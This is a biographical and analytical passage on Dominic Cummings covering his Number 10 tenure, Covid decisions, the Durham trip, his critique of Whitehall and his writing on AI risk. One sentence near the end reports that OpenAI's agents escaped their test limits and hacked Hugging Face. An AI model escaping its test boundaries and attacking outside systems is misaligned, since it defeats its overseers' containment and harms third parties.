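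On 13 February 2020 Johnson told Javid that he could stay as chancellor only if he dismissed all his advisers and let Cummings choose their replacements. Javid resigned, saying that "no self-respecting minister would accept those terms". Rishi Sunak, whom Cummings favoured, took the job, with a team of advisers shared between the Treasury and Number 10. A shared team could end much of the feuding between the two offices. But Robert Shrimsley of the Financial Times pointed out that governments often depend on a chancellor strong enough to fight bad ideas.

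Cummings advertised for recruits in a blog post on 2 January 2020. He asked for data scientists, software developers, economists and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills", and said he hoped to make his role "largely redundant" within a year. Applicants were to write to a private Gmail address, despite his earlier trouble with the Information Commissioner's Office. Most of the appointments reported to have come from the drive were on short contracts. They included Alison Wolf, an expert on education and skills, and the chemist Vernon Gibson. Andrew Sabisky resigned in February over past remarks about race, intelligence and eugenics, which a routine check would have found. Number 10 dismissed Will O'Shea, a data specialist, in July for calling on police to shoot Black Lives Matter protesters.

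Cummings often illustrates the obstacles he faced in Number 10 with its lack of a file-sharing system. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that when he arrived, three people in the building could not work on the same press release online. Two parts of the security establishment spent months arguing over whether Microsoft Teams or Google Docs was easier for China and Russia to intercept. They were still arguing when Covid arrived. Cummings and his colleagues then forced a decision and had GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, build a system. He said that four years after the argument began, Number 10 and the Cabinet Office were still having it and were about to pay consultants millions of pounds to study the question for a year.

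This is Cummings's version, and the officials who worried about Chinese and Russian interception may have had good reasons. But their worries do not explain why nobody below the prime minister's office could settle the question. Cummings told Patel a similar story about a data project that took two and a half years. He said the work itself took eight to twelve weeks, and emails about legal permissions took up the rest.

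#### The data science team

Cummings wanted people with technical training to be able to advise the prime minister directly. He dates the beginnings of Number 10's data science team to January 2020, but according to No10 Data Science, the government's page about the team, it formed in the middle of that year. When Number 10 advertised for someone to lead the team, Lloyd agreed in *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* that better use of data would help across government, but questioned what part Number 10 should play.

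In November 2024, in a conversation in Oxford that City Journal published, Cummings said that officials had given Keir Starmer a document on his first day as prime minister to "sign off on the destruction of this team". He said the Cabinet Office was now dismantling the team and pushing its people out, because a prime minister with better information than the Cabinet Office and the Treasury would threaten their power.

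Official records don't bear this out. Starmer took office on 5 July 2024. In UK Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2024), the minister Georgia Gould reported that the team had the equivalent of 21 full-time staff on 31 July, against a standing headcount of 25, and a budget of £2.347 million for the financial year. In a further answer on 11 September, also published by UK Parliament, she said that the team builds predictive models, assesses evidence for policy and tracks delivery. The journalist Sylvester later reported in the Observer that outside technology experts were joining the team as "innovation fellows", in a scheme she compared to Cummings's recruitment drive.

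These records show that the team still existed and kept recruiting after it was supposedly destroyed. They cannot show whether Starmer signed something on his first day, or whether officials tried to shrink the team and gave up. Some people may have left unhappily, which would be consistent with the four vacancies. Starmer's government did move other digital units out of the Cabinet Office in 2024, including the Incubator for AI, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Cummings may have confused those moves with what happened to this team.

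#### ARIA

The research agency took longer but is easier to credit to him. He had wanted a British equivalent of DARPA since his think-tank days, and the government promised at least £800 million for one in the March 2020 budget. Ministers announced the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in February 2021, after he had left, and Parliament passed the law creating it a year later. ARIA can fund projects that may well fail, and ministers exempted it from the usual procurement rules and from freedom of information law. The exemptions follow from Cummings's view that such controls make public bodies slow and timid, but they also make it harder for outsiders to find out how ARIA spends its money.

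### Covid

Cummings told MPs in 2021 that Number 10 had not been on a war footing in February 2020 and that "lots of key people" were skiing. The government planned to slow the spread of the virus rather than stop it. By 13 March it was clear that cases were several times higher than officials had estimated and that the plan risked overwhelming the health service. That weekend Cummings and Ben Warner, a data scientist he had brought into Number 10, pressed Johnson to change course. According to UnHerd (2025), Cummings warned that London needed a lockdown to stop the health service collapsing within days. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

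The Sunday Times reported that Cummings had taken a different line in February, summarising it as "herd immunity, protect the economy and if that means some pensioners die, too bad". Number 10 called the report "a highly defamatory fabrication". His actions in March are less disputed. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, praised his analysis of the country's predicament in mid-March and his "commendable action" in changing the strategy, though she is severely critical of him in other respects.

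In April the Guardian revealed that Cummings had been attending meetings of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises ministers in emergencies. Number 10 said he went to understand the discussion and sometimes asked questions. But two people at the meeting on 18 March said he had pressed for a faster lockdown, with pubs and restaurants closed within two days. They closed on 20 March. He was probably right about the urgency. But ministers were telling the public that they were following independent scientific advice, and that advice is less independent if the prime minister's adviser has argued for a particular answer at the scientists' meetings.

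Cummings cites the Vaccine Taskforce more often than any of his other achievements. In March 2020, by his account to Patel, he and others concluded that the normal system could not buy vaccines fast enough. They proposed a separate body, and Johnson freed it from the usual rules on procurement and hiring. Cummings has credited Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, with pressing for it. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, ran it. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to approve a Covid vaccine. Cummings's contribution was to get the prime minister to back other people's expertise. He complains that Whitehall later closed the taskforce instead of copying it.

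Cummings invited Hanbury Strategy, the company of his former Vote Leave colleague Paul Stephenson, to work for the government, and the Cabinet Office gave it a £580,000 polling contract without competition. Another polling contract went to Public First, the firm of James Frayne, Cummings's former partner at the New Frontiers Foundation. The High Court ruled in 2021 that the Public First award gave an appearance of bias, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling the next year.

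#### His evidence and the Inquiry's findings

Cummings gave evidence to two Commons committees for seven hours on 26 May 2021. He apologised for his own failures as well as the government's, and regretted not sounding the alarm earlier. He said that Johnson was not fit to lead the country through the pandemic and had rejected a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in autumn 2020. He also said that Johnson had talked of letting bodies "pile high" rather than ordering a third lockdown, a remark Johnson denies making. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, should have been sacked for lying, Cummings said. The committees asked for documents to support the allegations against Hancock. Cummings did not supply them in time, and Jeremy Hunt, who chaired one of the committees, said the allegations should count as unproven.

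In written and oral evidence to the Inquiry in October 2023, Cummings put much of the blame on Johnson's constant changes of mind, which he called "trolleying", after a shopping trolley that veers about. Other people's messages and notes from the time support him. Simon Case, then a senior official in Number 10, complained in August 2020 that Johnson changed strategic direction every day. Vallance wrote in his diary of "ridiculous flip-flopping". Hallett accepted this account and found that Johnson's wavering delayed decisions, particularly between the summer and autumn.

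The Inquiry also largely agreed with Cummings about timing. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the first lockdown should have started a week earlier, and a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the second. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said the earlier start would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. That figure comes from modelling and depends on how people would have behaved without an order to stay at home. In *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, Phillips approvingly quotes critics who reject it. A week before the 23 March lockdown was 16 March, just after the weekend when Cummings was urging Johnson to change course.

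Hallett wrote that Cummings contributed significantly to "a culture of fear, mutual suspicion and distrust", and used offensive and misogynistic language, including in an attack on Helen MacNamara, the second most senior official in the Cabinet Office. Cummings told the Inquiry that he had been much ruder about men. Case was so wary of him that he took his job in Number 10 only on condition that Cummings would not give him instructions. Hancock recalled Cummings telling a morning meeting that decisions did not need to go to the prime minister. Hancock had a grievance against Cummings, but MacNamara had written at the time that Cummings was "making the elected PM a puppet".

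Hallett concluded that Cummings had tried to take decisions that belonged to Johnson, and had ordered work without Johnson's express authority. She added that Johnson was content with this. Cummings also helped bring about the departure of Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service, and persuaded Johnson to try to move MacNamara to another department. Both actions probably broke the rule against advisers managing civil servants, but he now had the prime minister's backing, as he had once had Gove's. Hallett did not hold him solely responsible for the atmosphere. Other senior people behaved badly, and Johnson did nothing about it.

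Cummings dismissed her report as "a mix of Inspector Clouseau, coverups and rewriting history" and published long lists of what he considered its mistakes and omissions. Phillips, who advised Number 10 on science, says the lists closely match his own experience. UnHerd reported that in December 2025 Cummings told a Spectator podcast that the first lockdown was defensible because the government had no testing and no working plan, and that it was "very different" from the later ones. He was less favourable to later restrictions than he had been in 2021, when one of his main complaints to MPs was that Johnson had refused an autumn lockdown.

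#### Durham and Barnard Castle

On 27 March 2020, the day Johnson tested positive for Covid-19, Cummings told officials in a meeting to send planes to China to collect protective equipment for hospitals. That night he drove 264 miles with his wife and four-year-old son to his parents' farm near Durham. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror reported the journey on 22 May.

Three days later he told journalists in the garden of Number 10 that his wife had fallen ill and he had feared they would both become too weak to look after their son, whom relatives in Durham could care for. He developed symptoms the morning after the drive to Durham. On 12 April he drove about 30 miles to the town of Barnard Castle and back, which he said was to check that his eyesight was good enough for the journey to London. Johnson had already said that Cummings acted "responsibly, legally and with integrity". Durham police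 concluded that the drive from London was not an offence and that the trip to Barnard Castle might have been a minor breach, and took no action. In a YouGov poll after the press conference, 71 per cent of people thought he had broken the rules and 59 per cent thought he should resign. A year later he told MPs that threats to his family's safety had also been a reason for leaving London, and that leaving this out had been a "terrible misjudgement".

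*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used 220,755 responses to a University College London survey from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in their government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, with those in Scotland and Wales rating their own devolved governments. Confidence in England fell from 22 May, most steeply around the day of the press conference, and had not recovered by the end of the period. There was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. People did not lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine either, so the change was not a general loss of hope.

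The timing and the comparisons are strong evidence that the affair damaged trust, but they don't show how much of the damage came from the journey and how much from Johnson's decision to defend it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the affair might have been a "last straw", because trust was already lower in England. The evidence that people then followed the rules less is weaker. Compliance was already declining, and Fancourt and colleagues found only that the gap between England and the other two nations widened afterwards.

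### Leaving Number 10

Lee Cain, the director of communications and a Vote Leave ally, announced his resignation on 11 November 2020 after a row over whether Johnson should make him chief of staff. Two days later photographers took pictures of Cummings leaving Number 10 by the front door with a cardboard box.

Cummings denied threatening to resign over Cain and said he was keeping to the plan in his January blog post, to be largely redundant by the end of the year. The Times reported that Johnson had told him to go and that he would spend his remaining time working from home on mass testing. Hallett records that he resigned after his relationship with Johnson broke down. He may well have meant to leave around Christmas, but the timing, on a Friday evening two days after his ally Cain resigned, suggests that this departure was not planned. He also had not become redundant in the sense he meant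 in January, when he hoped to build an office that would work without him.

By his own account, Cummings had disagreed with Johnson about the purpose of that office since the first weeks after the election. In January 2020 Johnson told him that journalists were complaining about unreturned calls and that it was time to make friends with them. Cummings replied that Number 10 had been a "media entertainment service" for twenty years, and that Johnson should spend his time on a few large problems, such as science, productivity and defence procurement. He wanted to promote ministers for what their departments achieved, not for their interviews. The government kept ministers off Today, the BBC's main morning radio news programme, for a few months, but dropped the boycott when Covid came. In July 2021 Cummings told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that by mid-January 2020 he and his allies already expected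 that by the summer they would either have left Number 10 or be trying to replace Johnson.

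## His writing on government and artificial intelligence

Cummings wrote a great deal before he entered Number 10, and writing has been his main public activity since he left. His older blog attacked Whitehall and included notes on military history, physics and the management of the Apollo programme. Its numbered series "On the referendum" continued long after the vote. In 2021 he began a newsletter on Substack, partly for paying subscribers. Much of it is reading notes in a series called "People, Ideas, Machines", after a saying of the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd, who ranked them in that order. The series has covered the wartime diaries of Alanbrooke, Churchill's chief military adviser, the CIA's spy-hunter James Angleton, and T. S. Eliot on culture. Cummings also gives lectures and interviews, which discuss many of the same subjects much more briefly.

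### Why he thinks the British state fails

The clearest statement of the theory is by Cummings, in *What needs to change about the British government*, the Spectator's edited transcript of the Pharos Lecture he gave in Oxford in June 2025. His newsletter essay on the Cabinet Office, from the same summer, supplies the history. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Ministers cannot choose or remove the officials who work for them. The personnel system answers to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, so officials have little reason to care what ministers want.
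2. Politicians don't fight this, because they spend their days on the media and their own promotion.
3. Officials who fail therefore keep their jobs or rise.
4. Able people stay out of such a service, or leave it.
5. Insiders run every attempt at reform, so reform fails. Only changing the people, ideas, institutions and tools together will work.

He has believed much of this for years. The day after Cummings started in Number 10, Johnstone (2019) reviewed his proposals in *Permanent civil service ‘an idea for the history books’*. They included abolishing permanent secretaries.

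David Lloyd George and the official Maurice Hankey created the Cabinet Office in December 1916, when the old arrangements could not cope with the war. By Cummings's account, its founders agreed that it must not control appointments, advise the prime minister on policy or interfere with ministers' responsibility for their departments, all of which it now does. Cummings says officials sent Johnson appointments to approve on Friday nights, with the bishops on top. No prime minister has really chosen bishops for a century, so Johnson was already ticking everything when he reached the posts that mattered. Cummings told him he could refuse, and Johnson wrote "No!" on some of them. Johnson's principal private secretary then told Cummings that a prime minister could do this in theory, that it was very unwise, and finally "YOU CAN'T!"

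In the lecture Cummings called ministers' meetings "fake" because, he said, officials write the conclusions beforehand. He also said he did not attend cabinet once in 2020. He blamed the same system for Keir Starmer's cut to pensioners' winter fuel payments, tracing the cut to a Treasury official's list of priorities. The chancellor announced the cut and the prime minister defended it for months, so although the Treasury may well have already had the idea, the example shows at most that two politicians accepted bad advice.

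He thinks politicians put up with all this because their attention is elsewhere. UnHerd (2024) reported him telling a conference that many Conservative MPs were "fundamentally not interested in power" and "completely absorbed in 24-hour news". In the lecture he said that they adopt whatever story the media is telling, drop it when it collapses, and forget they ever believed it. His example was social media, which they saw as irrelevant in 2008, a wonderful help to Barack Obama in 2012 and a form of mind control by 2016.

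His main example of rewarded failure is Chris Wormald, the top official at the health department when Covid arrived, whom Starmer made Cabinet Secretary in December 2024. He also complains that officials have to change jobs about every two years to be promoted, and describes meeting a new head of Chinese cyber operations who had spent the previous two years on special educational needs. In his newsletter in May 2026, Cummings wrote that officials had pushed out brilliant people his team had recruited, and that some of them went to companies such as the AI developer Anthropic.

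In his plan, a new prime minister would dismiss many senior officials on the first day, close the Cabinet Office and take over its functions, and end the Treasury's control of long-term budgets. A named person would be responsible for each project. Ministers could hire and fire staff in their departments and would answer to Parliament for the results. The plan would also abolish the commissioners who oversee civil service recruitment and repeal parts of the 2010 Act that protects officials.

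He took this case to Parliament on 14 October 2026. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026) lists him as the only witness that day. The Irish Times' *Dominic Cummings stuns peers with rant about Britain's 'duff' political system* (2026) described his performance as abrasive. The blog post *He has learned nothing and forgotten nothing* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a passage from the newspaper's report in which Cummings called the impartial civil service a "fake charade" and asked for the return of the system that preceded the 19th-century reforms, "under which the British Empire grew and we took over the world". The blogger suggested asking the world for its view of that last claim.

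Cummings's account of Whitehall's history is itself doubtful. He likes to compare the Whitehall of William Pitt in 1795 to SpaceX, because it promoted young talent and took procurement seriously. But the reformers of the 1850s were trying to end a system in which the powerful found posts for their relatives and clients. Cummings admits that nepotism was normal and says it was sometimes a quick way to find great talent. The army's supply system broke down in the Crimea while patronage was still in place, and the Empire kept growing for decades after the reforms.

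### How well the theory holds up

People who governed after Cummings have repeated parts of his complaint. According to the BBC's *Starmer and Dominic Cummings now agree on one thing*, senior figures in Starmer's government repeatedly said in private that Cummings had been right about Whitehall. Darren Jones, chief secretary to the prime minister until July 2026, told MPs that officials said "all the time" that he could not do things "because of the constitution" (Self, 2026, *Darren Jones*).

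Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, gave evidence to the Lords inquiry four weeks after Cummings. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he said that a government's failure to deliver can damage its legitimacy as much as abuse of power. He described a "thicket of rules", many of which ministers had added after a mistake, creating a review body, an independent process or a pause before a decision to stop it happening again. He was sure each had been well meant, but said that together they slowed governments down.

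Neither man has any reason to flatter Cummings, so their agreement with him is some evidence for his view, although all three have an interest in blaming the machinery of government for what went wrong under them. Cummings blames a caste that protects itself, while McSweeney blames well-meant rules that have piled up. If McSweeney is right, new people would run into the same rules. He wants Parliament, not the prime minister, to decide which rules to remove, and to keep those that prevent abuse of power.

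The claim that nobody can remove failing officials has held up less well. *What Labour should have learnt from Dominic Cummings* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) reports that Starmer moved Wormald out in February 2026, little more than a year after appointing him. Cummings himself had helped to remove Mark Sedwill, Wormald's predecessor but one. In the lecture he said that a prime minister has "literally no role whatsoever" in managing permanent secretaries, but in the Cabinet Office essay he wrote that a prime minister can insist on replacing an official and could quickly reverse the whole shift of power. The essay is more accurate, but it implies that the problem is prime ministers not using their powers, which is a weaker reason for abolishing institutions.

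His record also makes him an awkward advocate for restoring ministers' authority. He complains that they have become "non-player characters", the computer-controlled figures in a video game, yet he stayed away from cabinet and helped to drive out a chancellor in a dispute over control of the chancellor's own advisers. He says in the essay that Rishi Sunak's people dropped the resulting joint team of advisers as soon as he left.

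The case for an impartial civil service doesn't depend on its efficiency. Freedman thinks many of Cummings's complaints have merit, but points out that rules on contracts exist for good reason. James and Renwick, of University College London's Constitution Unit, told the Lords inquiry that the service acts mainly as a "soft" check, which governments can overrule if they accept the political damage. Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, agrees with Cummings that officials don't owe the state a higher duty than they owe ministers. But he concludes that the service is highly vulnerable to a government determined to weaken democratic institutions. He opens with the example of Johnson and Cummings discussing ways round the Benn Act.

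Cummings thinks officials are too powerful, while Yong thinks they are nearly defenceless. Both could be right, if officials run whatever ministers neglect but give way to a determined prime minister. If ministers can replace officials for obstructing a good policy, they can also replace them for objecting to an unlawful one. Cummings's answer to this is a stronger House of Commons, though in 2019 he had wanted it closed for five weeks.

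He is least reliable on political violence. He told his Oxford audience that Britain, "practically alone in the world", had avoided political violence for centuries and was now "only random viral posts away" from riots getting out of control. The Northern Ireland conflict, which killed about 3,500 people, contradicts the first claim. The warning about riots has some basis, since they spread through English towns in summer 2024 after false posts about the murder of three girls in Southport. But the police regained control within a fortnight, and the courts were soon jailing rioters.

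### The 2019 post on artificial general intelligence

Cummings applied his theory to AI before he entered Number 10. In *On the referendum #31*, posted in March 2019, he began with Project Maven, a crash programme at the Pentagon to analyse drone video automatically. Six people ran it at first, and none was an AI expert. They brought in companies and academics, had people label more than 150,000 images, and kept testing prototypes with the analysts who would use them. The first algorithms were in use against Islamic State just over six months after the project began.

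Cummings took these details from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and concluded that the Pentagon's own bureaucracy had been harder to overcome than the enemy. He also used the older example of the tank. Everyone could see its potential after the First World War, but German officers did most to work out how to use it. He feared that an arms race would push America and China to apply such lessons to military AI while the rest of government stayed as wasteful as ever.

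The race could also be very expensive. An analysis he quoted estimated that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the largest AI experiment until then, had cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The analysis assumed that no country would spend more than 1 per cent of GDP on one experiment, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project cost. For America that is about $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and at that rate of growth costs would reach it in five or six years.

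Cummings thought this ceiling was too low. He argued that money had not limited the Manhattan Project, and that General Leslie Groves, who ran it, would have got more if he had needed it. He considered American defence spending at the height of the Cold War a better guide, which would raise the ceiling five to eight times or more, to at least $1 trillion. Politicians who understood how badly things could go might spend even more. In practice, no single experiment came near $200 billion on that timetable. Companies have also paid for most of the race, though Cummings mentioned that some people in Silicon Valley were already calculating the costs.

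Cummings saw two problems with secrecy in AI research. He assumed that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind and its rivals, so any dangerous breakthrough would leak almost at once to people who employ spies. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from warning a team about a danger it has missed. Both problems favour openness, which has worked well for internet security because many people can find and repair a system's weaknesses. But this method depends on surviving the failures, and with something more intelligent than its makers, "you have to get it right on the first try", as he quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Are we snookered?!" Cummings asked. He thought the alignment problem, making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, might have no solution, or perhaps one that only an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual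 work, could find.

The dilemma is real, but he left out a possibility. A government can send its own experts to examine a company's system without publishing how to build it. They may miss something, but outsiders wouldn't have to rely on a leak to learn of a danger.

Cummings did not claim to know when AGI would come, and called himself "extremely non-expert but interested". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Two physicists whom Cummings counted among the cleverest people he had met thought it would take dozens of Nobel-scale ideas, and considered 50 to 80 years a better bet than 20. He cited Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible and three years later produced one. Since even the best experts can be this wrong, he argued, governments should prepare early. He wanted a new global institution,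 and an alliance of technical people, political "renegades" and the public to force governments to accept it.

### What he has said about AI since 2024

By November 2024 he had little hope that existing states would cope with AI. In the Oxford conversation that City Journal published, he compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more infectious or deadly. He said governments had regulated this research disastrously before Covid and had failed to control it even afterwards. He called the problem "almost trivially simple" compared with AI, because experts can weigh the benefits and risks and write rules, whereas the people building the most advanced AI disagree about the basics. He argued that governments unable to handle the simpler problem would not handle AI.

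This is a reasonable worry, though governments had taken some action. The White House issued a stricter policy on such research six months before he spoke, and in May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for the most dangerous work. He was right that governments were slow, since Trump's order came more than five years after the pandemic began.

In the same conversation he opposed a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and others that America should race to a decisive lead in AI and then negotiate with China from strength. They reasoned that a two-year lead in superintelligent systems might be worth decades of ordinary progress. Cummings replied that if America announced it was about to make every existing weapon irrelevant, China would take extreme measures to stop it rather than wait to negotiate. Leaders in 1914 misjudged one another even with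 weeks to decide, and he warned that nuclear powers may have only twenty minutes and might not know whether a person or an AI system was behind what they were seeing. He wanted Washington to calm the dispute over Taiwan instead.

He has good historical grounds for expecting miscalculation. He is less convincing about what should replace the race, since a quieter Taiwan policy would not by itself stop either country from building more powerful systems. He also had a practical objection, based on his theory of government. He said the America that built the atomic bomb "doesn't exist anymore", because people like Groves now run companies such as SpaceX.

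His emphasis has changed since then. In the Pharos Lecture he described AI mainly as a force that would hit failing governments over the next five years and make the present school system obsolete, and he did not mention alignment. In May 2026 he mocked people in Westminster for believing both that "AI is totally fake" and that "we must totally control it". He wrote that they were attacking Tony Blair for urging them to take AI seriously while mathematicians were announcing that it had helped to solve important problems. He predicted that AI and four years of a serious government would get rid of more than 95 per cent of the political class he despises.

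In 2019 Cummings wanted controls on AI because it might kill everyone. His current complaint is about people who want to control it because they hate its owners, so he hasn't simply reversed his position. But he now spends more effort ridiculing the wrong reasons for control than saying what kind he would accept.

Britain's own record is the most direct test of his pessimism. In 2023 Sunak's government set up an AI taskforce modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth, whose essay on AI and nationalism Cummings had recommended in the 2019 post. The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute, which employs technical specialists to test leading companies' models, some of them before release. It was one of the first bodies of its kind, and it was created by a state that Cummings says shuts out talent. He could fairly reply that the government did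 this by copying what worked in 2020, but it managed without the change of regime he considers necessary.

Starmer's ministers also reported that they had delivered 75 per cent of the promises in their AI action plan. But in June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the wider programme had no clear plan for the promised digital state. It warned that hype, such as a supposed £45 billion a year in savings, encouraged the belief that over-optimism would be rewarded, a criticism that resembles Cummings's own. A month later, according to Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026), Andy Burnham's new government was disbanding the science and technology ministry, the institute's parent department.

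The same MPs wrote to the AI minister in September, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), they asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. They also objected to Matt Clifford remaining chair of ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Cummings admires the close ties between Pitt's ministers and private industry, and such ties produce this sort of conflict of interest.

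The state did better in November, when attackers used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. According to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham told MPs three days later that officials had followed a rehearsed plan and taken services offline. He said regular payments had continued and there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data. This was a prime minister's early account of his own government's performance, but it describes officials who had prepared for an AI-enabled attack.

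### A new party, and Farage

Cummings has given up on both parties that have governed Britain since the war. In 2024 he proposed a new one, the Startup Party, to replace the Conservatives. In the May 2026 newsletter he was still appealing for the people it would need, asking for "a coalition of great people" to leave their careers for some years and take over Westminster. He thought they could win a big majority with ideas from Lee Kuan Yew, such as personal accounts for health and welfare that people could leave to their heirs tax-free, and using the navy to stop migrant boats.

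He has also become friendlier towards Nigel Farage, whom he worked hard to keep off television in 2016. The two have met, and Cummings has warmed to Reform UK, Farage's present party, as a way to finish off the Conservatives. In 2025 he wrote a newsletter post on how Farage could do that and win the next election, adding in the title that it would be "psychologically very hard for him". By Cummings's own theory, winning would be easier than governing, because Farage would still need people able to take over Whitehall and run it.
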